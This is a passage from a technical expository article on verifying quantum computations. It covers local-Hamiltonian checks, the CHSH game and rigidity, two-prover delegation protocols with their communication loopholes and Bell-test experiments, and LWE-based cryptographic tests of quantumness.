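If the pass rates differ by one percentage point, a standard bound shows that about 274,000 copies are enough to keep both kinds of error below one in a million. The number of copies needed grows with the size of the circuit, because a longer history lets a cheating prover spread its error over more steps. Broadbent's protocol needs about 2,240 rounds for the same confidence, whatever the size of the circuit.

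For large g, Watson's formula is close to 1.23/(g + 1)², so at 1,000 gates the lowest energy of a rejecting circuit is only about 1.2 millionths. Kitaev's original proof guaranteed only a smaller gap, proportional to 1/g³. The square in Watson's formula comes from random walks. If one undoes the gates mathematically, the gate terms become the matrix of a random walk along a line of g + 1 points. The walk takes on the order of g² steps to spread along the line, and the energy gap correspondingly shrinks in proportion to 1/g².

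The sampling also increases the number of copies needed. The sum D grows in proportion to the number of gates, g, so the difference between the pass rates (the gap divided by 2D) shrinks as 1/g³. Detecting a difference δ between two pass rates takes on the order of 1/δ² copies, which is g⁶ in this case, so doubling the length of the circuit multiplies the number of copies by 64. Gadgets increase the number further because their strong couplings increase D.

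Much of this overhead arises because honest provers also fail tests. *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* (Kalai, Khurana and Raizes, 2026) avoids this by using a restricted set of gates, for which each energy term is a single yes-or-no check on X and Z results. A valid history state passes every check. The protocol leaves out the output term and reads the output separately, when the clock shows the final time. A state that has nothing in common with a valid history fails a random check with probability at least a constant divided by M(g + 1)², where M is the number of terms and grows in proportion to g. Since a single failure exposes a faulty state, the number of checks needs to grow only as g³.

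Morimae and Fitzsimons also suggested measuring every qubit, instead of only two, so that one copy gives information about many terms. But Holler and Natarajan note that every known protocol of this type still has a polynomial overhead, because all known translations from circuits to local Hamiltonians have a shrinking gap.

A proof of the quantum PCP conjecture would help. The classical PCP theorem states that any efficiently checkable proof can be rewritten so that a verifier can check it with high confidence by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits. The conjecture makes the same claim for quantum proofs and qubits, and it has been open for more than twenty years. *Gap Amplification for Local Hamiltonians with Combinatorial Soundness* (2026) cites a 2013 result by Brandão and Harrow as one reason for doubt. They showed that parallel repetition, the most basic classical way to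 widen the gap, cannot work for QMA-hard Hamiltonians unless the conjecture is false or QMA equals NP.

Sun and Vidick (2026), in *Probabilistically Checking Quantum Proofs, with Interaction*, avoid the problem by allowing more than one message. They first widen the gap to a constant by combining many small checks into large ones, each entirely in X or entirely in Z. A large check involves too many qubits for the verifier to read, so the verifier gets the prover's help by sending blocks of the state back over several rounds. An error-correcting code limits how the prover can tamper with these blocks. The number of qubits the verifier reads grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, and soundness holds even against provers with unlimited computing power.

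## The CHSH game and what a winning score proves

Every verifier described so far needs a small quantum device to prepare or measure qubits. A verifier can be fully classical if it questions two provers that cannot communicate with each other. The provers play a simple game repeatedly, and if they win often enough, they must share an EPR pair and measure it in a particular way. Reichardt, Unger and Vazirani (2012) explain in *A classical leash for a quantum system* that two devices are necessary because the setup does not limit computing power, so a single device could simulate the quantum system on a classical computer and give exactly the same answers.

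The game comes from a 1969 proposal by John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, and is named after their initials. It simplifies John Bell's earlier experiment on entanglement.

### The rules and the classical limit

The verifier draws two random bits, x and y. It sends x to one prover, conventionally called Alice, and y to the other, called Bob. Alice answers with a bit a and Bob with a bit b, and they win if

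a XOR b = x AND y.

In other words, the answers must differ when both questions are 1 and match otherwise. Alice and Bob can agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate during the game. If they could, they would always win, because Alice could tell Bob x and answer 0, and Bob could answer x AND y.

Without entanglement, each prover has only four plans: always answer 0, always answer 1, repeat the question, or answer its opposite. The table shows how many of the four question pairs each combination of plans wins.

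| | Bob: always 0 | Bob: always 1 | Bob: repeat y | Bob: opposite of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: always 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Alice: always 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Alice: repeat x | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Alice: opposite of x | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

No combination of planned answers wins on all four question pairs. Three of the pairs require matching answers, which forces all four planned answers to be equal, and equal answers lose when x and y are both 1. Choosing plans at random, even with shared random bits, only averages the entries in the table, so classical provers win at most 75 percent of the time.

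### A quantum strategy that wins 85 percent

Suppose Alice and Bob share an EPR pair. Measuring a qubit "at angle θ" means asking whether it is in the state cos θ|0⟩ + sin θ|1⟩ (answer 0) or in the state −sin θ|0⟩ + cos θ|1⟩ (answer 1). Alice measures at 0 degrees (the Z basis) if x is 0 and at 45 degrees (the X basis) if x is 1. Bob measures at 22.5 degrees if y is 0 and at −22.5 degrees if y is 1.

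If Alice measures at angle α and gets 0, Bob's qubit is left in the state cos α|0⟩ + sin α|1⟩. Bob, measuring at angle β, then also gets 0 with probability cos²(α − β). The same holds for the answer 1, so their answers match with probability cos²(α − β). For the three question pairs that require matching answers, the angles differ by 22.5 degrees. When both questions are 1, the angles differ by 67.5 degrees, so the answers match only 14.6 percent of the time. Alice and Bob therefore win with the same probability whatever the questions are:

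cos²(π/8) ≈ 85.4 percent.

This involves no hidden communication. Each prover's answer, taken alone, is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whichever question the other received.

### The quantum limit

In 1980 Boris Tsirelson proved that no quantum strategy does better. To see why, count the answer 0 as +1 and the answer 1 as −1. Let the matrices A₀ and A₁ stand for Alice's measurements on the two questions, and B₀ and B₁ for Bob's. Each matrix squares to the identity, and Alice's matrices commute with Bob's because the provers act on separate systems. The Bell operator of the game is

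C = A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁,

and the probability of winning is ½ + ⟨C⟩/8, where ⟨C⟩ is the average of C in the shared state. The classical limit of 75 percent corresponds to ⟨C⟩ = 2.

Now write C as A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁) and square it. The squares of the two parts add up to 4, and the cross terms combine into a single product:

C² = 4 − [A₀, A₁][B₀, B₁].

Here [A₀, A₁] = A₀A₁ − A₁A₀ is the commutator, which is zero when the order of the two measurements makes no difference. If either prover's measurements commute, C² equals 4 and the score cannot exceed the classical limit, even if the provers share entanglement. The size of each commutator is at most 2, so C² is at most 8 and ⟨C⟩ is at most 2√2. The provers therefore win with probability at most ½ + √2/4 = cos²(π/8).

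To reach this limit, both commutators must be as large as possible, which happens when Alice's matrices anticommute (A₀A₁ = −A₁A₀) and Bob's do too. X and Z are the standard example of anticommuting matrices.

A score near the limit forces the measurements to anticommute approximately. Suppose Alice and Bob win 85 percent of the time, so ⟨C⟩ is 2.8. The average of C² is then at least 2.8² = 7.84, and the product of commutators must supply at least 3.84 of it. Bob's commutator contributes a factor of at most 2, so Alice's must turn the shared state into a vector of length at least 1.92. Applied to the shared state, A₀A₁ − A₁A₀ and A₀A₁ + A₁A₀ give two vectors whose squared lengths add up to 4. The second vector is zero when the measurements anticommute exactly, and here its length is at most √(4 − 1.92²) = 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 2. If Alice measures a single qubit, her two bases must be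 between 37 and 53 degrees apart, and the ideal is 45. *Robust self-testing of the singlet* (McKague, Yang and Scarani, 2012) uses the same square to derive a general bound on the second vector's length, which shrinks with the square root of the shortfall in the score.

### Why anticommuting measurements make a qubit

The verifier does not know whether Alice holds a qubit at all. The device could contain any number of particles. But suppose it has two measurements with outcomes ±1, Z′ and X′, that anticommute exactly. Take any state |v⟩ on which Z′ gives +1 for certain. Then

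Z′X′|v⟩ = −X′Z′|v⟩ = −X′|v⟩,

so Z′ gives −1 for certain on the state X′|v⟩. Applying X′ again leads back to |v⟩. X′ therefore pairs every state in the "+1" half of the device's state space with one in the "−1" half. We can relabel |v⟩ as |0⟩|v⟩ and X′|v⟩ as |1⟩|v⟩. With these labels, Z′ acts as Z on the first part, X′ acts as X on it, and neither affects the second part. The first part is a qubit in every respect that matters to the two measurements.

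This qubit can be spread across more than one particle. For example, take the measurements Z⊗Z and X⊗I on two ordinary qubits, where I leaves the second qubit alone. These measurements anticommute, and together they define a qubit whose value is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

The maximum score also determines the shared state. Let Z′ = (B₀ + B₁)/√2 and X′ = (B₀ − B₁)/√2 on Bob's side. If B₀ and B₁ anticommute, these are valid measurements that also anticommute, and

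C = √2 (A₀Z′ + A₁X′).

⟨C⟩ can reach 2√2 only if A₀ always agrees with Z′ and A₁ always agrees with X′. Agreement in Z restricts the state to the form |00⟩|u⟩ + |11⟩|w⟩, where u and w describe everything else in the two devices. Agreement in X means that swapping |00⟩ with |11⟩ leaves the state unchanged, so u and w must be equal. The state is therefore an EPR pair alongside some unused systems. The review *Self-testing of quantum systems* (2019) derives such agreements by writing 2√2 − C as a sum of two squares, both of which must vanish at the maximum.

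### The rigidity theorem

Dominic Mayers and Andrew Yao introduced the idea of identifying a quantum device from its answers alone, and called it self-testing. Their test also identifies an EPR pair, but it uses more measurements than CHSH and checks for correlations that never reach 2√2. Physicists had known since 1992 that a perfect CHSH score identifies an EPR pair. Real experiments never achieve a perfect score, so the result was of little use until someone showed that a nearly perfect score identifies the state approximately.

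Reichardt and colleagues proved this in 2012 and called it rigidity. The theorem uses a local isometry, which is a change of description that each prover could carry out alone. It preserves lengths and angles and may add new systems. For example, it could swap the qubit hidden in the device into a fresh one. The theorem states that there is a constant c with the following property. If provers that cannot communicate win with probability at least cos²(π/8) − ε using the state |ψ⟩, then there are a local isometry V and a state |junk⟩ such that

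‖V|ψ⟩ − |EPR⟩|junk⟩‖ ≤ c√ε

and, for each of the four measurements M in the game,

‖VM|ψ⟩ − (M\*|EPR⟩)|junk⟩‖ ≤ c√ε,

where M\* is the corresponding measurement in the ideal strategy. The same V and |junk⟩ work for all four.

The square root is the best possible because the score varies smoothly around its maximum. Shifting an angle of the ideal strategy by a small amount δ lowers the score by only about δ². McKague and colleagues independently proved a weaker version in the same year, with the fourth root of ε instead of the square root.

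The constant in the bound matters too. Orthey and Stobińska-Moretto (2026), in *Robust self-testing of a maximally entangled qubit pair with arbitrary binary measurements*, prove a version that allows for imperfect detectors, in which the distance is at most about 135 times the square root of 2√2 − ⟨C⟩. Since two states are never more than 2 apart, this bound is informative only if the provers' chance of winning is within about 0.003 percentage points of the limit. They also quote a much better bound, by Jędrzej Kaniewski, that covers the state but not the measurements. Under this bound, provers who win 85 percent of the time share a state with at least a 98 percent overlap with an EPR pair. An unentangled state can have an overlap of up to 50 percent, and Kaniewski's bound exceeds that when the provers win more than about 76.3 percent of their games. A score of 85 percent is therefore strong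 evidence of an EPR pair, although the proven guarantee for the measurements is much weaker.

### What the score leaves open

The score cannot show where in the device the qubit is or what else the device contains. The device might also hold a record of earlier games or more entangled pairs. The theorem guarantees only that these extra systems have almost no effect on the answers in this game.

It also cannot distinguish a strategy from its complex conjugate. Replacing the imaginary unit i with −i in every state and measurement leaves all probabilities unchanged, so no conversation with the provers can reveal the difference. This is harmless in the CHSH game, because X, Z and the EPR pair involve only real numbers. But the third standard measurement, Y, has the entries i and −i, and Reichardt and colleagues note that a prover that always measures −Y instead of Y gives the same statistics.

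A verifier can at least force the prover to use the same sign for every qubit. Holler and Natarajan describe a way to do this with two provers. The verifier asks Alice to jointly measure two qubits from different EPR pairs, which leaves Bob's two qubits entangled with each other. If this produces an ordinary EPR pair, Y measurements on Bob's qubits should always give opposite results. If Bob used Y on one qubit and −Y on the other, the results would match, and the verifier would notice.

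All of this assumes that the provers cannot communicate. The verifier has to enforce this physically, for example by keeping them far apart, or replace the requirement with a cryptographic assumption.

### How many games to play

A single win proves little, since classical provers win three games out of four. Suppose that honest provers win 85 percent of their games and the verifier accepts if they win at least 80 percent. After 100 games, classical provers still have about a 15 percent chance of reaching 80 wins. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, shows that after n games the chance of an error in either direction is at most

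exp(−2 × 0.05² × n).

This bound falls below one in a million at 2,764 games. It also covers classical provers that remember earlier games, because the 75 percent limit applies to each new game whatever happened before.

Showing that the provers are close to the ideal strategy takes far more games than showing that they are not classical. The verifier needs on the order of 1/ε² games to estimate the score to within ε, and the distance in the rigidity theorem is proportional to √ε. Halving that distance therefore takes 16 times as many games.

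### From one pair to many

Checking a computation takes many EPR pairs, but the score in one game certifies only one pair and leaves the rest of the device unconstrained. Repeating the game helps, because measuring a pair destroys its entanglement and the provers cannot create more without exchanging quantum systems. A long run of near-optimal games must therefore use up a lot of entanglement. Showing that this entanglement consists of separate pairs is harder, because the qubits for different games might overlap, or Alice and Bob might choose which qubit to use next based on their earlier answers.

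Applying the theorem to one game after another does not work because the error grows too quickly. Replacing the actual strategy in the first game with the ideal one introduces an error of about √ε into the second game, doing the same in the second introduces an error of about ε^(1/4) into the third, and so on. Even ignoring constants, an initial error of one in a million would grow to 0.65 after five games.

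Reichardt and colleagues avoided this by using the fact that any measurement on one half of an EPR pair has an equivalent on the other half. In the analysis, one can pretend that Bob carries out Alice's later measurements. Bob's actions cannot disturb the qubit that Alice has already measured, so Alice's own later measurements cannot have disturbed it much either. The qubits for different games must therefore be nearly separate. A further step shows that the provers cannot use the correlations between their past answers to coordinate a change of qubits. If every one of n games is within ε of the optimum, apart from a probability of at most ε, then the whole strategy is within

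κ n^κ ε^(1/κ)

of one that measures n separate EPR pairs in turn, where κ is a constant. The verifier plays many blocks of n games, checks the total number of wins and concludes that a randomly chosen block is probably close to ideal. The error now grows polynomially with n, but that still means that certifying more pairs requires a score closer to the optimum.

### The Pauli braiding test

Tests that play all the games at the same time had a similar weakness. Natarajan and Vidick (2016), in *Robust self-testing of many-qubit states*, found the first test for n EPR pairs whose error does not grow with n. They did not treat the pairs one by one. For a string s of n bits, let X(s) be the measurement that multiplies the X results of all the qubits where s has a 1, and define Z(t) in the same way for a string t. These measurements obey three rules:

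X(s)X(s′) = X(s + s′), Z(t)Z(t′) = Z(t + t′), X(s)Z(t) = (−1)^(s·t) Z(t)X(s).

The sum adds the strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, and s·t is the number of positions where both strings have a 1. If that number is odd, X(s) and Z(t) anticommute and so define a qubit, usually spread over many particles. The earlier example, X⊗I and Z⊗Z, has s = 10 and t = 11.

The verifier tests the rules on random strings, using three kinds of round:

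- In a linearity round, it names a basis, X or Z, and sends Alice two strings. Bob gets a dummy string together with either one of Alice's strings or their sum. Bob's answer must match Alice's answer for the same string, or the product of Alice's two answers for the sum.
- In an anticommutation round, it sends both provers strings s and t with an odd overlap, and they play a CHSH game on the qubit that X(s) and Z(t) define.
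- In a consistency round, it checks that the provers use the same measurements in the other two kinds of round.

Neither of the first two kinds of round is enough on its own. Classical provers can pass every linearity round by sharing a secret string u and answering according to whether its overlap with the question is even or odd. Provers with just one EPR pair can pass the anticommutation rounds. But the provers must use the same measurements throughout, and only something close to n EPR pairs satisfies all the rules.

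Linearity rounds adapt a classical test by Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld, which checks a table of 2ⁿ values by comparing three random entries at a time. If a table passes with probability 1 − ε, it agrees with an exactly linear table on all but a fraction of about ε of its entries, however large n is. Holler and Natarajan describe the quantum version in terms of group theory. A theorem by Gowers and Hatami shows that measurements that approximately satisfy the rules of the group are close to measurements that satisfy them exactly. If the rules include anticommutation, the only exact solution is X and Z on n qubits, apart from any unused systems.

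With CHSH as the inner game, honest provers pass the whole test about 95 percent of the time. If the verifier uses the magic square game instead, honest provers always pass, because quantum provers can win that game every time. If the provers come within ε of the best possible score, their state has an overlap of at least 1 − O(ε^(1/8)) with n EPR pairs. The eighth root makes this guarantee weak. Ignoring constants, an overlap of 90 percent requires ε to be about 10⁻⁸, though this requirement does not depend on n.

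The questions are about 2n bits long, although each answer in the linearity rounds is only two bits. *Low-degree testing for quantum states, and a quantum entangled games PCP* (2018) reduces the total communication exponentially.

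## Checking a whole computation with two entangled provers

Rigidity lets the verifier work out what Alice and Bob share and how they measure it, but the games described so far don't carry out a computation. Reichardt and colleagues used rigidity to build a protocol in which a classical verifier directs any quantum computation by exchanging ordinary messages with two provers. Most of the time the verifier only tests the provers, but occasionally it runs the computation, using messages that each prover could equally well have received during a test.

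### Gates by teleportation

The computation relies on quantum teleportation. Suppose Alice holds a data qubit |ψ⟩ and both qubits of an EPR pair. A Bell measurement on two qubits reveals whether they agree in the Z basis and whether they agree in the X basis, but not the value of either qubit. If Alice measures the data qubit and one qubit of the pair this way, the pair's other qubit ends up in the state XᵃZᵇ|ψ⟩. The outcome determines the bits a and b, and all four combinations are equally likely. The measurement thus moves the data to a new qubit and encrypts them with a one-time pad whose key is the measurement result.

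If the pair's far qubit has already been through a gate, the data arrive with that gate applied. With a Hadamard gate, for example, the far qubit ends up in the state

H XᵃZᵇ|ψ⟩ = ZᵃXᵇ H|ψ⟩,

so the verifier swaps a and b in its record, as in Broadbent's protocol. CNOT works in a similar way with two pairs. Since these gates are not enough for every computation, Reichardt and colleagues add a gate G that rotates a qubit by 22.5 degrees. If exactly one of a and b is 1, G leaves an unwanted Hadamard on the data. Alice then removes it by teleporting the qubit again, through a pair that contains a Hadamard.

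Bob supplies the prepared pairs without sending any qubits. He and Alice start with many shared EPR pairs. When he measures several of his halves jointly in a suitable basis, Alice's matching qubits collapse into a pair with the gate already applied, up to X and Z corrections that can be worked out from his results. He works on eleven qubits at a time, enough for one of each kind of state that Alice might need. The verifier then tells Alice which qubits to connect with Bell measurements.

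### Four tasks that look alike

The verifier secretly picks one of four tasks. Each begins with blocks of CHSH games, and in three of the tasks the verifier changes its instructions at a randomly chosen block. The table shows what Alice and Bob do in that block.

| Task | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| CHSH games | plays CHSH | plays CHSH |
| Check of Bob's states | plays CHSH | prepares states |
| Check of Alice's Bell measurements | makes Bell measurements | plays CHSH |
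| Computation | makes Bell measurements | prepares states |

Each prover sees only its own column. When Alice receives CHSH questions, she cannot tell whether Bob is also playing CHSH or preparing states, so she has to behave the same way in both cases. The timing of the messages could reveal what the other prover is doing, so the verifier follows a fixed schedule and fills the gaps with dummy messages.

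The soundness argument starts from the CHSH games. If the provers win them often enough, rigidity implies that both measure separate EPR pairs almost ideally. Alice must then also measure honestly while Bob prepares states, so the verifier can use her results to check his work. The CHSH games certify only her X and Z measurements. These measurements do not identify every quantum state, but Reichardt and colleagues prove that they identify the states Bob has to prepare.

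The verifier uses Bob's CHSH results to check Alice in the same way. Alice first rotates her qubits by 22.5 degrees to match Bob's measurement angles. If she then reports that two of them agree in the Z basis, and Bob has measured both partner qubits in that basis, his two results must also agree. The verifier rejects if it finds a single contradiction. Alice can't tell the computation from the check of her Bell measurements, and Bob can't tell it from the check of his states, so both must do their parts correctly in the computation too.

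The checks do not show that Bob carries out the right operations. He could shift all his qubits by one place in an early round and measure the shifted qubits from then on. His later operations would all be wrong, but the states on Alice's side would still be right. The proof still holds because it needs only correct states from Bob and correct operations from Alice.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

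In the computation, unlike in the tests, the verifier's next instruction to Alice after a G gate depends on earlier results, including Bob's. This difference could have broken the protocol, and Reichardt and colleagues give an example of how provers could exploit it. Bob measures 20 EPR pairs and reports the results, and the verifier asks Alice to measure one of about a million other pairs, which it identifies by a 20-bit number. Alice compares this number with her halves of Bob's 20 pairs and cheats only if they match. In a test with a fixed number, the chance of a match is less than one in a million. But if the verifier uses Bob's results as the number, they always match, so Alice always cheats.

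The actual protocol prevents this by placing the prepared states at random positions. When the data need a Hadamard correction, the verifier directs Alice to the position of a pair that contains one. It could instead fix Alice's instructions in advance and swap the two positions in its instructions to Bob. Both procedures produce exactly the same joint distribution of messages, and the order in which the provers act doesn't matter because they work on separate systems. Alice's instructions therefore look the same to her as in a test that doesn't depend on Bob's results. This also makes the protocol blind, because each prover sees only random messages whose distribution depends solely on the size of the circuit.

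### Why cheating does not pay

Let δ be the probability that the verifier runs the computation. Cheating in the computation can raise the provers' overall chance of acceptance by at most δ. The proof shows that any strategy that makes the computation noticeably more likely to accept a false claim must fail at least one of the three tests with probability above 6δ. The verifier runs each test about a third of the time, so these failures lower the provers' overall chance of acceptance by about 2δ, which is more than they could gain by cheating.

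The argument works only if δ is tiny. With the constants in the proof, δ is less than one in 10¹⁶ even for a circuit of five gates, so the verifier has to repeat the protocol an enormous number of times to distinguish true claims from false ones. The protocol is efficient only in the theoretical sense that the resources it uses grow polynomially with the size of the circuit.

A 2017 experiment used a protocol of this type to run a three-qubit circuit that factors 15. Coladangelo, Grilo and colleagues (2017) write in *Verifier-on-a-Leash* that about 6,000 CHSH tests were enough only because the experimenters assumed that the devices behaved independently and identically each time. A device with a memory could violate that assumption.

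### Imitating a verifier that sends qubits

Matthew McKague's protocol, from about the same time as Reichardt and colleagues', divides the work among many provers. They share the graph state of a measurement-based computation, and each honest prover makes only one measurement. The number of provers grows polynomially with the size of the computation, and the verifier has to keep all of them from communicating with each other. Coladangelo and colleagues estimate that the protocol needs resources of at least 2¹⁵³ × g²² for a computation with g gates, compared with g⁸¹⁹² for Reichardt's.

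Their "leash" protocol uses two provers again, and the resources it needs are almost proportional to g. It is based on the variant of Broadbent's protocol in which the verifier keeps one half of each EPR pair and measures it. In the leash protocol, Bob makes these measurements instead of the verifier, and Alice runs the circuit on encrypted qubits, as Broadbent's prover does.

The verifier must make sure that Bob measures as instructed. Bob needs five kinds of measurement: X, Y, Z and two that lie halfway between X and Y on the sphere used to picture a qubit. Coladangelo and colleagues extended the Pauli braiding test to cover all five, with an error that does not grow with the number of qubits. The verifier sends Bob a random sequence of measurements in both the test and the computation, so he cannot tell them apart. The verifier then chooses qubits whose measurements suit the computation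 or Broadbent's X-test or Z-test, and tells Alice which to use.

If Bob is honest, the computation part has the same guarantees as Broadbent's protocol, so a false claim passes with probability at most 7/9. If the provers cheat to raise that probability above 5/6, they fail the test of Bob's measurements with at least some fixed probability. The verifier can run that test often enough that cheating doesn't help them, so the gap between the probabilities of passing for true and false claims does not shrink as the circuit grows.

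The leash protocol takes more rounds for deeper circuits, because Alice has to wait for a reply after each layer of T gates. The "dog-walker" protocol, from the same paper, needs only one exchange with each prover. The verifier forwards Alice's measurement results to Bob, together with the input, and Bob works out the remaining measurements himself. The protocol is therefore not blind. Although the verifier passes Alice's results to Bob, she cannot use them to signal to him. An honest Alice's results are uniformly random bits, and because she cannot tell the computation from Broadbent's tests, she would risk being caught if she reported anything else. A further test checks that Bob makes the measurements he chooses, by comparing his results with Alice's wherever they measured the same pair in the same basis.

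### Testing an energy in one round

*Relativistic verifiable delegation of quantum computation* (Grilo, 2017) reduces the exchange to a single round in which the verifier questions both provers at once. Like Morimae and Fitzsimons, Grilo translates the circuit into an XZ Hamiltonian. Alice prepares the history state, teleports it to Bob, and reports her Bell measurement results to the verifier. Bob measures each qubit in X or Z, as the verifier tells him.

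Bob can measure without waiting for Alice's results. If the teleported qubit arrives as XᵃZᵇ|ψ⟩, the verifier flips Bob's answer to a Z measurement when a is 1 and his answer to an X measurement when b is 1. The corrections never change which measurement Bob should make, so the verifier can apply them after both provers have answered. This does not work for the T gates in Broadbent's protocol, where the right measurement depends on earlier results.

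Sometimes the verifier instead runs the Pauli braiding test, which checks that the provers share EPR pairs and that Bob measures correctly. Bob can't tell this test from the energy test. Alice can, but she doesn't know which qubits Bob will measure in X and which in Z, so her best strategy is to teleport a state with the lowest possible energy. If the circuit rejects, even the lowest energy is too high. An earlier game by Natarajan and Vidick needed seven provers because the verifier had to test that they had all committed to the same encoded state, a test that Grilo's game doesn't need.

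The protocol is not blind, because Alice must know the circuit to prepare its history state. It also inherits the shrinking energy gap, and needs about ng² EPR pairs for a circuit of g gates on n qubits, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### What one leaked bit can do

All these protocols allow the provers to agree on a strategy beforehand and to share random bits and entanglement. Honest provers need the entanglement to pass the tests. The danger is that the provers communicate after receiving the questions and before answering them.

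In the CHSH game, the provers win every time if Bob learns Alice's question x, but they can fool the verifier without a leak in every game. Suppose Alice always answers 0. Bob answers x AND y whenever he learns x, which happens in a fraction p of the games, and answers 0 in the rest, where they win 75 percent. Their overall score is then

0.75 + 0.25p,

which reaches the quantum limit of 85.4 percent when p is √2 − 1, or about 41 percent. Two classical devices with such a leak would get the same score as ideal quantum provers, and the verifier would conclude that they share EPR pairs when they share none.

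Provers that share real entanglement could do even more harm by communicating a single bit. In Reichardt's protocol, Alice cannot distinguish the computation from a check of her Bell measurements, but Bob knows whether he is preparing states or playing CHSH. If he told her which he was doing, she could pass every test and reverse the final result whenever the verifier ran the computation.

The verifier must also not ignore missing answers. Suppose the provers agree on a guess for y before each game, and Bob stays silent whenever it is wrong. In the remaining games the guess is right, so Alice can use it to answer x AND y while Bob answers 0. If the verifier discards the unanswered games, the provers get a perfect score without exchanging any messages during the games.

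### Distance and timing

In principle, the speed of light can keep the provers from communicating in time. Suppose Alice and Bob are each 1,000 kilometres from the verifier, on opposite sides. Questions and answers each take 3.3 milliseconds to travel between the verifier and a prover. If Alice forwards her question to Bob, an answer from him that uses it cannot arrive until 13.3 milliseconds after the verifier sent the questions. If the verifier rejects answers that take that long, honest provers have about 6.7 milliseconds to make their measurements. In Grilo's protocol this could be enough for a fast device, since Alice can prepare the history state beforehand.

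A deadline alone does not show where the provers are. If both secretly moved to within 500 kilometres of the verifier, they could receive their questions, exchange a message and answer in 6.7 milliseconds. Grilo also describes how to prevent this attack. A general remedy is to place trusted equipment at two distant sites to issue the questions and record when the answers arrive. For one question to influence the answer to the other, a signal would then have to cross the distance between the sites, wherever the provers were.

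This method does not work for the leash and dog-walker protocols, because the verifier has to finish an exchange with one prover before it can send certain questions to the other. Coladangelo and colleagues therefore assume that the provers do not communicate. Reichardt's protocol has the same problem because its teleported gates need corrections along the way.

Physicists have enforced the separation for the CHSH game itself. In "loophole-free" Bell tests, the devices are too far apart to exchange a signal in time, and the experimenters do not discard games because of missing answers. In 2015 a group in Delft did this with electron spins in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart, a distance that light covers in 4.3 microseconds. The spins won 196 of 245 games, or 80 percent, over 220 hours of measurement. Groups in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, did loophole-free tests with photons that same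 year and obtained much stronger statistical evidence. In 2023 a Zurich group used superconducting circuits 30 metres apart and ran more than a million games, winning about 75.9 percent.

These experiments rule out classical devices that do not communicate, but checking a computation requires much more. The Zurich score is below 76.3 percent, where Kaniewski's bound begins to certify an EPR pair. Grilo's provers would also have to share many high-quality pairs at once and store them until the questions arrived. And however far apart the provers are, they can coordinate their answers in advance if they can predict the verifier's random choices.

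### Proofs beyond quantum computation

In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved that entangled provers can, in principle, convince a classical verifier of far more than the result of a quantum computation. Their theorem, MIP\* = RE, covers the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. If the program stops, two provers can convince the verifier that it does, even though no computer can solve the halting problem in general. But the theorem does not require the honest provers to be efficient, and the entanglement they need can exceed any computable function of the program's length. Aaronson and colleagues point out that in the protocols of McKague, Reichardt and Grilo, by contrast, each honest prover needs only a polynomial-time quantum circuit and polynomially many entangled pairs.

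## A one-way function as a test of quantum behaviour

Two-prover protocols work only if the verifier can keep the provers from communicating. Testing a single device avoids this problem, but a device with unlimited computing power could fake quantum behaviour classically. *A Cryptographic Test of Quantumness and Certifiable Randomness* (Brakerski, Christiano and colleagues, 2018) therefore assumes a limit on the device's computing power. Its test uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. A device that passes has done something no efficient classical program can do, though the test doesn't check the result of any particular computation. Paul Christiano also co-wrote *AI safety via debate* (2018), a proposal for supervising AI systems.

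### Learning with errors

The test's security depends on learning with errors, or LWE, the problem of finding a secret list of numbers from linear equations that are all slightly wrong. Regev's *The Learning with Errors Problem* gives an example with four unknowns and arithmetic modulo 17, where only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The secret is s = (0, 13, 9, 11), and the table shows three of the equations checked against it.

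| Equation | Left side for the secret | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8 | 262, remainder 7 | +1 |
| 13s₁ + 14s₂ + 14s₃ + 6s₄ ≈ 16 | 374, remainder 0 | −1 |
| 6s₁ + 10s₂ + 13s₃ + s₄ ≈ 3 | 258, remainder 3 | 0 |

Without the errors, four independent equations would be enough to find the secret quickly by eliminating one unknown after another. With errors, this method fails almost at once. Subtracting seven times the first equation from the second removes s₁, but the error becomes −1 − 7 = −8, which is as far from zero as a number can be modulo 17. The best algorithm in Regev's survey takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

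Regev introduced the problem in 2005 and linked it to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (2024) explains that anyone who could solve random LWE equations efficiently could also use a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems approximately, even in the hardest cases. One of these problems is to estimate the distance between the two closest points of the grid. *Classical Hardness of Learning with Errors* (2013) shows a similar result without using a quantum computer. Neither result proves that LWE is hard, because nobody has proved that the lattice problems are hard.

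### Two functions with the same outputs

Let A be the table of coefficients in the equations, s the secret and e the list of errors. The verifier publishes A and the right-hand sides, u = As + e. These define two functions:

f₀(x) = Ax + noise

f₁(x) = Ax + u + noise.

If x₁ = x₀ − s, then Ax₁ + u = Ax₀ + e, so before noise is added, the two outputs differ only by the small errors e. In Regev's example, x₀ = (1, 2, 3, 4) has the partner x₁ = (1, 6, 11, 10). For the three equations in the table, Ax₀ is (16, 5, 1) and Ax₁ + u is (0, 4, 1). Corresponding entries differ by at most 1, since 0 follows 16 modulo 17. The functions add fresh random noise much larger than e, which makes the two outputs practically indistinguishable. This requires a modulus far larger than 17.

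Cryptographers call a pair x₀, x₁ with f₀(x₀) = f₁(x₁) a claw. Every output has one, but finding it would solve the LWE problem, because x₀ − x₁ is the secret s. The verifier can still find claws because it generates A together with a trapdoor, extra information that makes the equations easy to solve. To anyone else, A looks random. Given an output y, the verifier uses the trapdoor to remove the noise and find x₀, then subtracts s to get x₁. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Quantumness* (2026) defines trapdoor claw-free functions as pairs of functions that share their outputs and are hard to invert without the trapdoor.

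### The test step by step

Leaving out the noise, the test works as follows:

1. The verifier generates f₀ and f₁ with a trapdoor and sends the prover the functions but not the trapdoor.
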